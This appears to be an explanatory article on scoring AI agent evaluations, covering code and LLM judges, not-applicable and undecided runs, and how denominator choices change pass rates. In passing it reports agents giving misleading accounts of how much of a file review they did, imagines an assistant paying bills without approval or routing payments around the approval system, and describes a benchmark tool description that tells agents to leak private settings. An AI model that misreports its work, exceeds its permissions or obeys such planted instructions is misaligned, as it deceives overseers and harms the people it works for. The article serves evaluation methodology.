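# Pass rates, not-applicable cases and LLM judges: how to report evaluation results when many scenarios cannot be scored

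## How does two-stage scoring work, and why do some runs get no score?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model does in situations prepared in advance. Older evaluations mostly compared a model's answer to a question with a known correct answer. Many current ones test agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps with tools such as e-mail, a database or a payment system. Evaluators want to know how the agent did the job as well as how it ended, for instance whether the agent stayed within its permissions or described its own work truthfully. A program can check some of these points from the logs. Others depend on what a sentence means, and evaluators commonly use a second language model to judge them. Two-stage scoring combines the program with the second model and usually produces a pass rate.

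### The terms

A scenario is one test situation that evaluators set up for the model being tested. A run is one attempt by the model at one scenario, together with the record of its messages, tool calls and changes to files or accounts. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators normally run each scenario several times. A check is one thing the model must do, or must not do, in a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a scenario a "task", a run a "trial", the record a "transcript" and whatever scores the run a "grader".

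A verdict is a pass or a fail on one check in one run. A deterministic scorer is code that returns the same verdict every time it reads the same record. An LLM judge is a large language model that reads the record and instructions about the check, then returns a verdict, often with a short reason.

The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of runs that count. Evaluators do not all agree on which runs belong in this denominator.

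A pass rate from a limited number of runs is only an estimate. A confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated so that if the whole exercise were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true rate. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking work. In the single-turn half of the benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol fully passed 110 of 200 attempts, or 55.0%, with a 95% interval from 39.5% to 70.0%. The interval is wide largely because the 200 attempts cover only 25 different tasks, with eight attempts at each.

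A seed is a number that starts a random process, so the same seed in the same software gives the same random choices. Evaluation reports often use the word loosely to mean one repetition, so "five seeds" may just mean five runs of each scenario.

### What code and judges are each good at

Checks written in code are fast and cheap to run, and anyone with the records can repeat them. Rupawalla reran 25,952 deterministic checks over 1,600 saved attempts and reproduced every recorded verdict. An LLM judge graded 64 of the attempts twice, from identical requests, and gave the same verdict both times on 346 of 353 criteria (98.0%).

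Code is also better at rules that come down to matching a value. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, compared its combined pipeline of code and judge with a judge working alone. The lone judge had the whole conversation, every tool call and even the grader's source code, but it still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the pipeline caught. When it was also given the full server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Because the 27 include only violations the pipeline caught, the comparison cannot reveal any that both missed. The lone judge's misses make sense because the pipeline runs the match on the tool call's parameters, whereas the judge only reads the text and sometimes produces reasoning that excuses what the agent did.

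Code can find only the faults that somebody wrote a rule for. *trajectory-judge* (2026) ran a scorer with eight rules over 400 agent records that contained planted faults. The scorer caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, because no rule checked the required order of tool calls or the agent's written reply.

Code can also reject good work. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that grades programming work by running tests, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Common defects included tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, which failed correct programs, and tests that checked too little, which passed incomplete fixes. A deterministic scorer repeats such errors on every rerun, so getting the same verdict each time is not evidence that the verdict is right.

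Judges handle varied wording far better than code does. There are many correct ways to explain how to reset a password, and Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge*, the documentation of a testing tool, recommends a judge for such open-ended answers and code for anything whose format must be exact. According to Anthropic, a judge costs more than code, can vary between readings and needs calibration against human graders. Judges also make substantive mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, found that model-based verifiers tend to err towards accepting answers, though it also describes one that accepts almost no wrong answers and rejects 39.2% of the correct ones.

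### Three ways to combine them

In the most common arrangement, code scores the answers first and a language model judges those the code doesn't settle. The designer has to decide which of the code's results are final. In *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for olympiad-level problem solving, only acceptances are final. An answer passes if it matches the reference under the code's rules. Otherwise a language model checks it again, since it may be the same formula in another form. Out of 6,720 judgments, the rules accepted 739. The language model then accepted 1,753 of the 5,981 answers the rules had rejected. If the language model was right about those, the rules alone had found fewer than a third of the correct answers.

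*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) divided scoring between code and a judge differently. It tested whether agents asked to review a set of files reported honestly how much they had read. Code first checked the tool calls to see whether at least one distinctive line of every file had reached the agent. In 366 of 1,140 runs, every file passed this check, so the agent had no gap to disclose. For each of the other 774 runs, a judge compared the agent's report with a list of the files the agent had missed and decided whether the agent admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a complete review.

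Under either design, the judge gets only the runs that code could not settle, and there is no reason to expect the model to pass these at the same rate as the others.

In a second arrangement, the judge extracts facts and code applies the rule. For a check on payment approvals, the judge might list every message in which the model asked permission for a particular payment, with the time and the amount, and code would then test whether a matching request came before the money moved. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) works this way, with a prompt that tells the extracting model not to decide pass or fail. The rule is visible and stays the same for every run. Anyone who wants a stricter rule can apply it to the facts already extracted, provided the extraction covered what the new rule needs. However, code cannot repair a bad extraction. If the judge overlooks the message requesting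 permission, the code returns a fail with no sign that the list is incomplete.

The third arrangement leaves the verdict to the judge but requires it to quote its evidence, and code then searches the record for each quotation. This catches invented quotations but not real ones that the judge has misread. When a quotation can't be found, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) counts this against the judge but keeps the verdict, whereas *HyWe* (2026), a system that generates and filters records of agents doing web tasks, discards the judgment. The stricter rule removes some unfounded verdicts but leaves some records without a verdict.

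Most runs have more than one check, and there are different ways to combine the results. Anthropic describes requiring a weighted score to reach a threshold, requiring every grader to pass, or using a mixture of the two. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of regulated customer-service work, passes the deterministic part of a run, which is graded by code, only if every applicable hard check passes. A check that had nothing to examine is not applicable, so it cannot fail the run.

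### Runs that end without a pass or a fail

A check is applicable to a run if the situation it tests came up, so that the model could pass or fail. Otherwise, the check is not applicable (N/A). For example, a model that never had a bill to pay neither followed nor broke a rule about paying bills, so even a better judge could not score the run on that rule.

In an undecided run, by contrast, the check applied but the scoring produced no usable verdict. The scorer may lack its signal, which is the event or evidence in the record that it needs to decide. The judge may read everything and rightly report that the evidence does not settle the point. Or the judge's answer may be unusable. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies how prompt wording affects judges, classifies every judge call as a verdict, a refusal, or malformed output, meaning a finished answer from which the software cannot read a label.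 It never treats malformed output as the nearest verdict. Retrying does not always produce a verdict either. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on records of tool use, about 3.3% of the judge calls in the main experiment still had no verdict after two further rounds, and the benchmark excluded them.

The scoring software can also break. If a *CXBench* task refers to a rule that the grader does not support, the grader raises an error instead of recording a failure, because the agent did nothing wrong.

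A default setting may determine how such cases affect the final figure. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the evaluation framework Inspect, gives an example with four samples: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one judge reply that the software could not parse. If the evaluation continues past the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, which is one correct answer out of the two that received a verdict. Accuracy over all four samples would be 0.25.

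### The example: 200 runs of Model A

In this invented example, Model A is an office assistant that can pay suppliers. The evaluators run it 200 times to check whether it asks for approval before paying.

In 90 of the 200 runs no payment arises, for example because the supplier withdraws the invoice or a colleague has already paid it. These runs are N/A. The other 110 are applicable, and code checks them first. It passes a run if a request went through the company's approval form before the payment, and fails it if the model paid without first messaging anyone. That settles 60 runs, with 48 passes and 12 fails. In the remaining 50, the model wrote to somebody in ordinary prose before it paid. Deciding whether such a message amounts to a request for approval requires interpreting it, so these runs go to the LLM judge, which passes 30, fails 12 and leaves 8 undecided.

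| Group of runs | Pass | Fail | Undecided | N/A | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No payment arises | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Code decides | 48 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Judge receives | 30 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 50 |
| All runs | 78 | 24 | 8 | 90 | 200 |

Nothing in this table is in dispute, and it still yields at least four pass rates.

| Calculation | Pass rate | Treatment of the runs without a verdict |
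|---|---:|---|
| 78/200 | 39.0% | N/A and undecided runs both stay in the denominator and earn nothing |
| 78/110 | 70.9% | N/A runs drop out; undecided runs stay in and earn nothing |
| 78/102 | 76.5% | N/A and undecided runs both drop out |
| 168/200 | 84.0% | N/A runs count as passes; undecided runs stay in and earn nothing |

The third figure is the decided-only pass rate, which is passes divided by passes plus fails. The lowest and highest figures differ by 45 percentage points, even though Model A's behavior is the same in all of them. Almost all of that difference comes from the 90 N/A runs. The 8 undecided runs account for the smaller increase from 70.9% to 76.5%.

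Rupawalla carried out a real audit of nearly the same check. It covered nine tasks in which the models needed approval for certain payments and fee waivers, with 32 attempts at each task, or 288 in all. The models took such an action in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those they had no matching approval, a category that includes payments of the wrong amount. The audit excluded the other 33 attempts, in which the models took no such action. Most of these came from a single task, on seasonal lending, where the models made a payment covered by the audit in only 3 of 32 attempts. The models complied in 214 of the 255 scored attempts, or 83.9%. Counting the 33 excluded attempts as failures would lower the rate to 74.3%, and counting them as compliant would raise it to 85.8%. This range is much narrower than Model A's because only about one attempt in nine was N/A, compared with 90 of Model A's 200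 runs.

The choice of denominator can also change how bad a failure looks. In the file-review experiment, Smyth and colleagues found 622 runs in which the agent's report was misleading about its coverage. That is 80.4% of the 774 runs with an incomplete review, which is their headline figure, but 54.6% of all 1,140 runs. The headline figure measures how often agents give a misleading report after skipping a file, while the lower one measures how often a person who asks for a review gets a misleading report.

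## When does a check apply to a run, and who decides?

The denominator excludes Model A's 90 N/A runs because no payment arose in them. A person or a program had to establish that for each run. The author of a scenario may know in advance that it contains no bill, code may check for one during the run, or the judge may read the record afterwards and report that no payment arose. Evaluators use all three methods, sometimes within one benchmark, and each is prone to different errors. The most damaging error occurs when the situation does arise but the scorer misses it and records the run as N/A.

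### When the scenario's author decides

The author can settle applicability before any model runs, by listing with each scenario the checks that belong to it. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, did this for 555 tasks in customer support, sales, payments and similar work. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check the task declares. Some kinds of check are far more common than others:

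| What the check looks at | Tasks that declare it (of 555) |
|---|---:|
| Required tool calls | 529 |
| Details of those calls, such as the amount | 493 |
| Content of the agent's replies | 402 |
| Expected state of the records at the end | 180 |
| Order of the tool calls | 164 |
| Forbidden tool calls | 107 |
| Records that must stay unchanged | 45 |
| Forbidden details, such as another customer's ID | 31 |

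If a task does not declare a check, that check is absent from the task's results. Counting it as a pass would hide almost any failure in the bottom rows. An agent that broke the rule on forbidden details in all 31 tasks that have them would have a pass rate of zero, but counting the other 524 tasks as passes would raise it to 94.4%.

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also fixes applicability in advance and adds a category for missing results. Its 150 scenarios are structural-engineering jobs, most of which require the agent to turn a request or a drawing into a computer model of a frame, beam or truss and analyze it. Every check in every run gets one of four outcomes: pass, fail, inapplicable or unavailable. *Inapplicable* means that the scenario does not require the check, so the check is left out of the denominator. *Unavailable* means that the scenario requires the check but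 the result is missing, for example because the run timed out or the software could not parse the output. An unavailable check stays in the denominator and counts as a failure.

Whether a check is inapplicable or unavailable depends on the scenario's file, not on what a run contains. Of the 50 scenarios that start from an image or a drawing file, 47 require the agent to recognize the type of structure. Six systems attempted each scenario three times, so this check applied to 846 runs, 141 for each system. Both counts could be calculated before the first run.

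A list of checks made in advance covers only what its author foresaw. Banerjee and colleagues protect only the records that a task names, so an agent could damage some other record and still pass. They acknowledge that two other benchmarks guard unrelated records more broadly. A fixed list also doesn't account for a scenario that fails to produce the situation its author had in mind. For example, if a supplier withdraws the invoice halfway through one of Model A's runs, the approval check stays on the list even though there is no longer an invoice to approve.

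### When events in the run decide

The alternative is a trigger, an event in the run that makes the check applicable. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers to test whether agents notice that a fact has changed since they last looked it up. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and a session's location changes after the agent opens the page that lists it. In another, the agent approves insurance claims, and the reimbursement limit changes after the agent opens the policy page. Code makes the change at the agent's first relevant step after the old value has appeared. If the agent never opens the page, the change doesn't happen and the agent has no outdated information to catch.

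In the claims task, the researchers count such a run as a failure and report it separately. In the clinic task, they exclude it and replace it with a new run, because the intended test never took place. They wrote down both rules before the runs, and both are defensible. The claims instructions refer to the policy in force at approval, so an agent that never opened the policy page has arguably skipped part of the job. But the two pass rates mean different things, because the claims rate covers every attempt and the clinic rate covers only those in which the agent got far enough to face the change.

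For other problems, the clinic rules mostly depend on whether the test software or the agent caused them. If a notice appears on the screen but the test software fails to deliver the image to the model, the run does not count. If the agent runs out of its allotted steps, the run counts as a failure.

An earlier booking experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 shows what can happen when a rule blurs this distinction. A review page displayed the current information again before the agent confirmed its booking, and the agent succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The original rules would have voided any run in which the agent did not open the screenshot of that page, but the team had never enforced this. Enforcing it would remove three failures and leave 6 successes in 7 runs. A literal reading would also remove a run that never reached the review page, leaving 6 in 6. The same ten runs therefore give a success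 rate of 60%, 86% or 100%, depending on how the rule is applied. Kadu and colleagues point out that opening the screenshot and reaching the page are things the agent does, so voiding runs on those grounds can remove the runs that the review page was meant to influence. The voided runs would also have needed replacements, whose outcomes are unknown.

Model A's evaluators face a similar choice. They could apply the approval check when a bill falls due or when the model starts a payment. In the 90 N/A runs, the bill was gone before the model needed to act, so both triggers give the same count. The counts differ when a bill is due and the model forgets it. Under the second trigger, that run becomes N/A, so a forgetful model has fewer chances to fail. Under the first, the run still counts, and the evaluators have to decide how to classify it, since the model neither paid nor asked for approval.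 The first trigger is usually better because the model's behavior can't reduce the number of runs that count, but it needs a separate check on whether the bill was paid.

A trigger also has to belong to the right run. In *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study tests that involve several devices, such as a payment terminal and a phone. In their scheme, each requirement specifies its trigger, the device on which the effect must appear, and the identifiers that tie the evidence to one attempt. They tested it on 2,304 claims in which different attempts reused the same identifiers. A method that received all the records and the full rules, but not the links between records, passed 160 of the 1,532 claims that did not deserve a pass. Code that worked out the links first passed none of them. The experiment measured false passes, but linking records to the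 wrong attempt could also make a check look applicable to one run because of a payment in another.

### When the scorer cannot find its signal

When a scorer finds no trace of a payment, either the model made no payment or the scorer missed it. The log may stop early, or the model may have paid through a tool that the code does not check. If the scorer returns N/A in all these cases, the runs drop out of the denominator without anyone noticing.

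Suppose that 10 of Model A's 90 N/A runs did contain a payment, which the model made by e-mailing the bank directly without asking anyone. The true number of applicable runs is then 120, and the pass rate is 78/120, or 65.0%, instead of 70.9%. There is little reason to expect such errors to cancel out, because a model that bypasses the payment system leaves no record there and may well have bypassed the approval form too.

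The *StructureClaw* results show how large the effect can get. One check compares the forces and displacements calculated from the agent's model with reference values, which requires the software to first match every joint and member in the agent's model to the reference model. When Qin and colleagues restricted agents to general-purpose engineering guidance, only 337 of 1,350 runs produced a model that matched, and 329 of those also had the right forces and displacements. The researchers divide by all 1,350 runs and report 24.4%. A scorer that marked the unmatched runs N/A would divide by 337 and report 97.6%. With specialized guidance, the pass rate is 83.6% of all runs and 99.3% of matched runs, so excluding unmatched runs would shrink the difference between the two conditions from 59 percentage points to less than two.

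Scorers can also make the opposite error and return a verdict without relevant evidence. In one test that Liu and colleagues examined, a mechanical arm brings a phone near a terminal, and the phone should then open an application page. The software checked the phone's page using a screenshot of the terminal. On one set of devices, the check passed although the phone was showing its home screen. On another, it failed although the phone was showing a relevant page. On a third, the software failed to take a screenshot of the phone and still based its verdict on the terminal's image. The right label for that last case is "undecided" rather than N/A, because the arm had touched the phone to the terminal and so the check applied.

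### What makes a failure fair

Barres and colleagues give the fullest account of when a failure should count. In their benchmark, an agent spends a simulated workday in an organization where language models play its colleagues. The benchmark has 100 tasks, with 566 checks in total. In one task, the agent is a TV programming director whose schedule changes at short notice, and it may not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. A failed check counts against the agent only if five conditions hold.

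| Condition | What it requires | How the researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowable | The agent could have known what people expected of it | Each check cites the files, messages, events or people from which the agent could have learned it |
| Achievable | The agent could have done it from the starting state | A scripted run done correctly must pass every check |
| Discriminating | The check fails the behavior it names and passes what it should | 690 scripted runs, each with a deliberate mistake, must fail the checks written for them |
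| Posed | This run put the agent in the situation | Code confirms afterwards that the scripted events took place as written |
| Decidable | The record of the run can settle the question | The judge may answer "undecidable" |

Before using a task, the researchers test whether each check is knowable, achievable and discriminating. After each run, they examine whether the situation was posed and whether the record is decidable, since both can vary from run to run. A check is N/A in a run that never posed the situation, and undecided if the situation was posed but the record is not decidable.

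It is easy to overlook whether the agent could have known what a check expects. Barres and colleagues report that while building tasks they often found checks that penalized the agent for not knowing something nobody had told it. Software can confirm that a cited message exists, but deciding whether the message conveys the expectation takes judgment. Some problems went unnoticed until professionals did the workdays themselves. They disputed 79 failed checks, and a review found that 4 of these were unfair to a person following the brief. Three of the four came from one task in which a senior colleague orders the act that the check forbids.

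The tests have other gaps. For 92.8% of the checks, at least one scripted mistake causes a fail, but the tests don't show that the remaining 40 or so can fail. The code that verifies whether a situation was posed looks only for scripted events that fell due, and 47 of the scripted events and colleagues' moves happen only in response to something the agent does. If the agent never does it, the event never falls due and the run remains valid, so a check that depends on the event can reach the judge even though the situation never arose.

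### When the judge decides afterwards

The judge in this benchmark can answer pass, fail or undecidable, and it must give one of two reasons for "undecidable". The first is that the claim is too vague or contradicts itself. The second is "insufficient evidence", a label that the judge's instructions apply both to a run that cannot support a decision and to a situation that does not exist in the simulated world.

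Combining those cases loses information that the evaluators need. A second reading, a human reviewer or better logging might help when evidence is missing, but when the situation never arose, it is more useful to mark the check N/A or repair the scenario than to reread the record. The combined code also makes it impossible to calculate an applicability rate. For Model A, it would put the 90 N/A runs and the 8 undecided ones into one group of 98. The scorers would then seem to have settled only 102 of 200 runs, when they settled 102 of the 110 to which the check applied.

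The combined code creates another problem, because a run with an undecidable check gets no score. The advertiser task has 12 checks, so if the situation that one of them covers never arises, the verdicts on the other 11 could be discarded. This cannot have happened often in the published results, since only 53 of 6,000 runs still had no grade after three tries, for any reason. Barres and colleagues do make the missing distinction elsewhere in the same project, where a separate judge session audits the simulated colleagues and marks each of their rules as followed, broken or "n/a", meaning that the rule did not come up.

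A judge that decides whether a check applies can recognize situations that the author did not foresee, including those that arise only in conversation, where code has no reliable signal. But if the judge gives applicability and the verdict in one answer, it has already read how the agent behaved and may use N/A for any hard case. It is safer to ask first, as a separate question, whether the situation arose, and to require a quotation from the record that shows it. No quotation can establish that something never happened, so the judge's N/A answers deserve more human checking than its other answers.

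### Passes with nothing behind them

In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and is then called vacuously true. The rule "if Model A pays a bill, it asks for approval first" is therefore vacuously true in all 90 runs without a payment. Model A reached 84.0% in the first section because those runs counted as passes.

The same problem occurs in model checking, the automatic proof that a chip or program design meets a formal requirement. A requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer" holds in a design where no request can ever occur. Often requests can't occur because of a mistake in the design or the requirement, and the successful proof hides it. Researchers call this vacuity. One way to detect it is to replace the second half of the requirement with something impossible and run the proof again. If the design still passes, no request ever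 occurs and the original result was vacuous. Another way is to have the tool look for an example in which a request occurs and gets its answer.

Evaluators can use the first method directly. If they replace "asks for approval" in Model A's rule with something that no run contains, only the 90 runs without a payment still pass, and these are the vacuous passes.

Checks on what an agent must not do are the most likely to mislead, because an agent that does nothing passes all of them. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 16 systems each attempted 165 tasks with at least one prohibition once. The agents respected every prohibition in 2,408 of these 2,640 runs (91.2%), but they also completed the task in only 1,764 (66.8%). In the other 644 runs without a violation, the agent may have declined a forbidden action and then made an unrelated mistake, or it may never have got far enough to break a rule. Banerjee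 and colleagues list three reasons why a forbidden action may not occur: the model rejected it, the model failed to act, or the agent's software never offered the necessary tool at that point. Only the first is good evidence of compliance. The 91.2% is best read as the share of runs without a violation, which is a weaker claim than that agents comply that often when they have a reason and an opportunity to break a rule.

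A common remedy is to pair the prohibition with something the agent must do. The check in the advertiser task forbids an unapproved offer and also requires the agent to write to the advertiser about that night's show by 6:30 p.m., so an agent that stays silent fails. Qin and colleagues do something similar for requests that an agent should not carry out as they stand. An agent that runs no analysis might have been sensibly cautious or might have crashed, so it gets credit only if it also asked for the missing information, recovered from the problem or gave a suitable explanation. Pairing works, but when a combined check fails, readers can't tell which half went wrong. Two separate checks, with the prohibition scored only in runs where the agent could have broken it, would give more information.

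Vacuous passes can also come from the test itself. Liu and colleagues describe a test that required a screenshot with a visible QR code, but the software checked only that it had taken the screenshot. The image showed a menu with no QR code, yet the test was recorded as a pass and flagged for human review. In their scheme, a test with no requirements can never pass, because otherwise an author who forgot to write any would get a perfect result.

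### Exclusions and exceptions in medicine

Official measures of health care quality have long had to handle similar cases. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the country's largest public health insurance programs, distinguishes denominator exclusions from denominator exceptions. An exclusion removes a patient before anyone checks whether the patient received the recommended care. For example, a measure of breast cancer screening excludes women who have had both breasts removed. An exception removes a patient only if the care was not given and there is an accepted reason, such as the patient refusing a depression screening. A patient who is screened stays in the measure and counts as a success.

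The choice between an exclusion and an exception would change Model A's pass rate, which is 78/110, or 70.9%, with neither applied. Suppose that the manager who normally approves payments was on leave in 10 of the 110 applicable runs. In 4 of them the model got approval from a deputy and passed, and in the other 6 it failed. Treating the manager's absence as an exclusion removes all 10 runs and gives a pass rate of 74/100, or 74.0%. Treating it as an exception removes only the 6 failures and gives 78/104, or 75.0%.

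An exception never removes a success, so it can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. That may be reasonable in medicine, where a clinic deserves credit for care it provided in difficult circumstances and no blame for respecting a refusal. It is harder to justify in an AI evaluation, because the verdict helps determine the denominator. An error in the verdict therefore also causes an error in which runs are counted, and people look for excuses only among the failures. An evaluator who wants exceptions should also publish the rate without them.

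### Writing a rule and testing it

An applicability rule is usable if the evaluators wrote it down before the runs, can compute it without knowing the verdict, and have tested it on labelled runs. For Model A, the check might apply if the company's accounts show that a bill assigned to the model was due and unpaid at any point. Code can read this from the accounts, and the answer does not depend on whether the model asked for approval or whether the scorer recognized a payment. If the accounts are missing from the record, the rule should return "unknown" rather than N/A, because N/A should require positive evidence that no bill was due.

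To test the rule, people label a set of runs as applicable or N/A without seeing the verdicts. The rule can wrongly mark a run N/A or wrongly mark it applicable, and these two errors need separate rates. If the labellers go through all 200 runs and find the 10 hidden payments described earlier, the rule agrees with them in 95% of runs but misses 10 of the 120 applicable runs, all of which were failures. With only 90 runs marked N/A, a person could read every one.

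Ordinary runs may contain few of the rarer errors, so it helps to plant some. Kadu and colleagues had another AI model build 28 test records from real booking episodes, 10 of them sound and 18 with a deliberate defect. The code that checks whether an episode is a valid test accepted all 10 sound records and rejected 14 of the defective ones. In one of the four it wrongly accepted, the agent had already made its booking when the information changed, so there was nothing outdated left for the agent to catch.

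## Who is responsible when an applicable run gets no verdict?

In 8 of Model A's 110 applicable runs, the judge received the record but the evaluators got neither a pass nor a fail. How they should treat such runs depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | How it could happen with Model A | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| No usable answer from the model | It sends the manager an empty message and then pays | The model |
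| No usable verdict from the judge | The judge refuses, answers that it can't decide, or writes a reply without a verdict | The judge |
| Missing evidence | The judge's input lacks the message that the model sent before paying | The software that logs the run or prepares the judge's input |
| Broken machinery | The test computer crashes halfway through the run | The test setup |

An unusable answer from the model is normally a fail. Faults in the judge, the evidence or the evaluation software are measurement faults and leave the run undecided. To tell the two apart, evaluators can ask whether the same thing would have happened if nobody had been grading. A company using Model A would also get the empty message and the unapproved payment, but it would never encounter the judge's refusal.

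If one of the 8 undecided runs contained an empty message, it would become a fail, and the decided-only pass rate would drop from 76.5% to 78/103, or 75.7%. The change is small, but a model that often writes garbled output would score much higher if evaluators labelled those runs undecided. In *AgentJudgeBench*, the models being judged produced an empty or unreadable list of tool calls for about 5.7% of inputs. The researchers treated this as a gap in the models' ability and excluded those records without asking for new output. That makes sense in a test of judges, but in a test of the models it would remove some of their failures from the results.

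The model is responsible for a missing verdict only if it had a fair chance to give a usable answer. If the task never asks for a particular format and the scoring software can't read a correct answer written as an ordinary sentence, the evaluators are at fault.

### How Inspect sorts the cases

The scoring policy of Inspect, the framework from UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute), draws the line in much the same place. A scorer in Inspect can end in one of three ways:

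- **Scored:** the scorer returns a verdict on the model, which counts in the accuracy.
- **Errored:** the scoring itself fails, for example because of a bug or a lost connection. Inspect saves the error, and that scorer produces no score.
- **Unscored:** the scorer finishes without obtaining a verdict. Inspect saves an empty value with the reason, and the accuracy calculation skips it.

When Inspect can't parse a response, the result depends on whether the model being tested or the judge wrote it. If the model's answer lacks the required pattern, Inspect's standard scorers mark it incorrect. If the judge's reply contains no readable grade, Inspect leaves the sample (its word for one test item) unscored and records the reason as "grader_failed".

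An empty answer or a detected refusal can get a separate label, "no answer", which also counts as zero by default. Counting it as zero suits a test of ability better than a test of conduct. If Model A refuses to pay a suspicious invoice, it has not paid without approval, so a zero on the approval check would penalize it for being careful.

In the four-sample example from the first section, accuracy was 1/2 because only two samples received a verdict. Inspect stops an evaluation at the first error by default, so the evaluators must have configured it to tolerate errors. Suppose the sample with the scoring error had instead crashed while the model was still working. With the `score_on_error` option, Inspect would score whatever the model had done by then. If that partial work were incorrect, the sample would enter the denominator and accuracy would fall to 1/3. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes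 the option as meant for evaluations in which a crash is a meaningful result. Evaluators should decide whether to use it before they know which models crash most.

Repeated attempts can hide a missing verdict. By default, Inspect averages the attempts at each sample and then calculates accuracy from the averages. If one of two attempts is correct and the other is unscored, the average is 1.0, and the summary reports one scored sample and no unscored ones. A scenario with one pass and four unscored attempts would therefore count as much as one with five passes. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes other ways to combine attempts, including a majority rule that leaves the sample unscored when no value has more than half of the scores. Under any rule, evaluators should count missing verdicts from the individual attempts, which keep their original results. They also need to compare that count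 with the number of attempts they planned, because an attempt isn't counted as unscored if the scorer returns nothing.

### Judges that refuse, skip or give unreadable answers

*JudgeSense* gave 25 judges the same items from four tasks. In one task, the judge chooses which of two passages from a medical collection about COVID-19 better answers a query. A judge listed as claude-sonnet refused 24.7% of its calls on this task and returned malformed output on another 22.4%, so nearly half produced no verdict. Another Claude model refused 5.1% of its calls, and the other 23 judges refused none. Claude-sonnet refused nothing on the other three tasks, although it completed only part of one of them.

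The refusals depended on both the judge and the subject, so the missing verdicts were not a random sample. If Model A's judge refused to assess runs that mention suspected fraud, the evaluators would have no verdicts for the runs in which asking for approval matters most. The pass rate in the remaining runs would be a poor estimate of the pass rate in the missing ones.

Refusals are also easy to mislabel. Each provider marks them differently, so software that recognizes only one provider's marker would report no refusals from the others. It would probably record those refusals as formatting problems, and the evaluators might then rewrite the output instructions when they need a different judge.

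In Braintrust's evaluation software, evaluators can turn on "Allow skip", which lets the judge choose a reserved answer, Skip, instead of giving a verdict. A Skip returns a null score, which Braintrust leaves out of its averages. The effect on the average is the same as for an unscored sample in Inspect, but the judge chooses a Skip, whereas "grader_failed" means that the judge gave no usable answer.

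Braintrust intends Skip for N/A cases, where the scoring instructions do not apply, and tells evaluators to put the criteria for skipping in the prompt. If those criteria are loose, the judge may also skip difficult cases, and the average will treat both kinds the same way. In Model A's evaluation, the evaluators have already set aside the 90 runs without a payment, so none of the 50 runs that reach the judge is N/A, and any Skip among them should be counted as undecided.

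Some software replaces a missing verdict with a default one. In *trajectory-judge*, an unreadable reply would count as a finding that the agent did nothing wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of how judges' errors vary between versions of an agent, asks the judge once more and then counts a second unreadable reply as a fail. Neither default had much effect, because *trajectory-judge* had no unreadable replies in 2,000 verdicts and *Frozen Judges* reports only one in its main experiment. If a judge failed to return a verdict as often as claude-sonnet did on the medical passages, either default could decide the result.

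### Missing evidence

Even when a log is complete, the judge may not see all of it. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined software that turned agents' logs into text for a judge. It copied the messages but dropped every tool call, which left 53 of the 60 steps under assessment blank. The pipeline's checks didn't reveal this. One compared the files' digital fingerprints, but a match shows only that a file has not changed since it was created.

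Each judge read every step twice and could answer that it was unable to decide. The setup with Claude Opus 5 gave that answer at least once for every blank step when the text ended at that step. The other four setups sometimes abstained, but they also reported errors in blank steps. Of the 27 blank steps that were correct, GPT-5.6 Luna called 22 wrong in both readings. With the tool calls restored, it called 7 of 30 correct steps wrong, down from 23.

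The number of undecided runs can understate how often evidence was missing, because some runs with missing evidence are marked as fails and look like the agent's fault. Allowing the judge to abstain helps with some judges but is not a reliable safeguard. Evaluators also need to compare the judge's input with the original log before the judge reads it.

What evaluators can conclude from partial evidence depends on the check. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 tasks that each contain a safety risk. In one task, a tool's description tells the agent to send its private settings with every query, and code checks whether the service receives any planted fake secrets. If a secret arrives, the run counts as harmful even if the agent later refuses to continue or the run ends in an error. If the code can't collect the evidence and nothing else establishes harm,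 the outcome is unresolved and earns no credit for safety, because the benchmark's principle is that missing evidence cannot establish safety.

This works for a prohibition because one leaked secret proves a violation, while showing that nothing leaked takes a complete record. When the model is required to do something, a partial log can prove that it complied, but only a complete record can show that it didn't. If a partial log contains Model A's request for approval of a payment, we know it asked. If the log shows the payment but is missing the hours before it, the request may be in the missing part, so the run is undecided.

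Sometimes the evidence exists but the judge cites something else. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a standard format for evaluation records with seven possible outcomes for each check. Four are pass, fail, not applicable and unresolved. The other three are invalid evidence, incomplete evidence and evaluator error, which mean the evaluation was at fault and don't affect the agent's score.

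In Bousetouane's main example, a panel of language models decided 184 of 243 checks on an agent that assesses credit applications. In 49 of those decisions, the panel cited no acceptable evidence. Of these, 43 relied only on a quotation that appeared nowhere in the material, and 6 relied only on the user's message, which can't show what the agent did. Similarly, a supplier's e-mail thanking Model A for getting approval wouldn't prove that Model A had asked for it.

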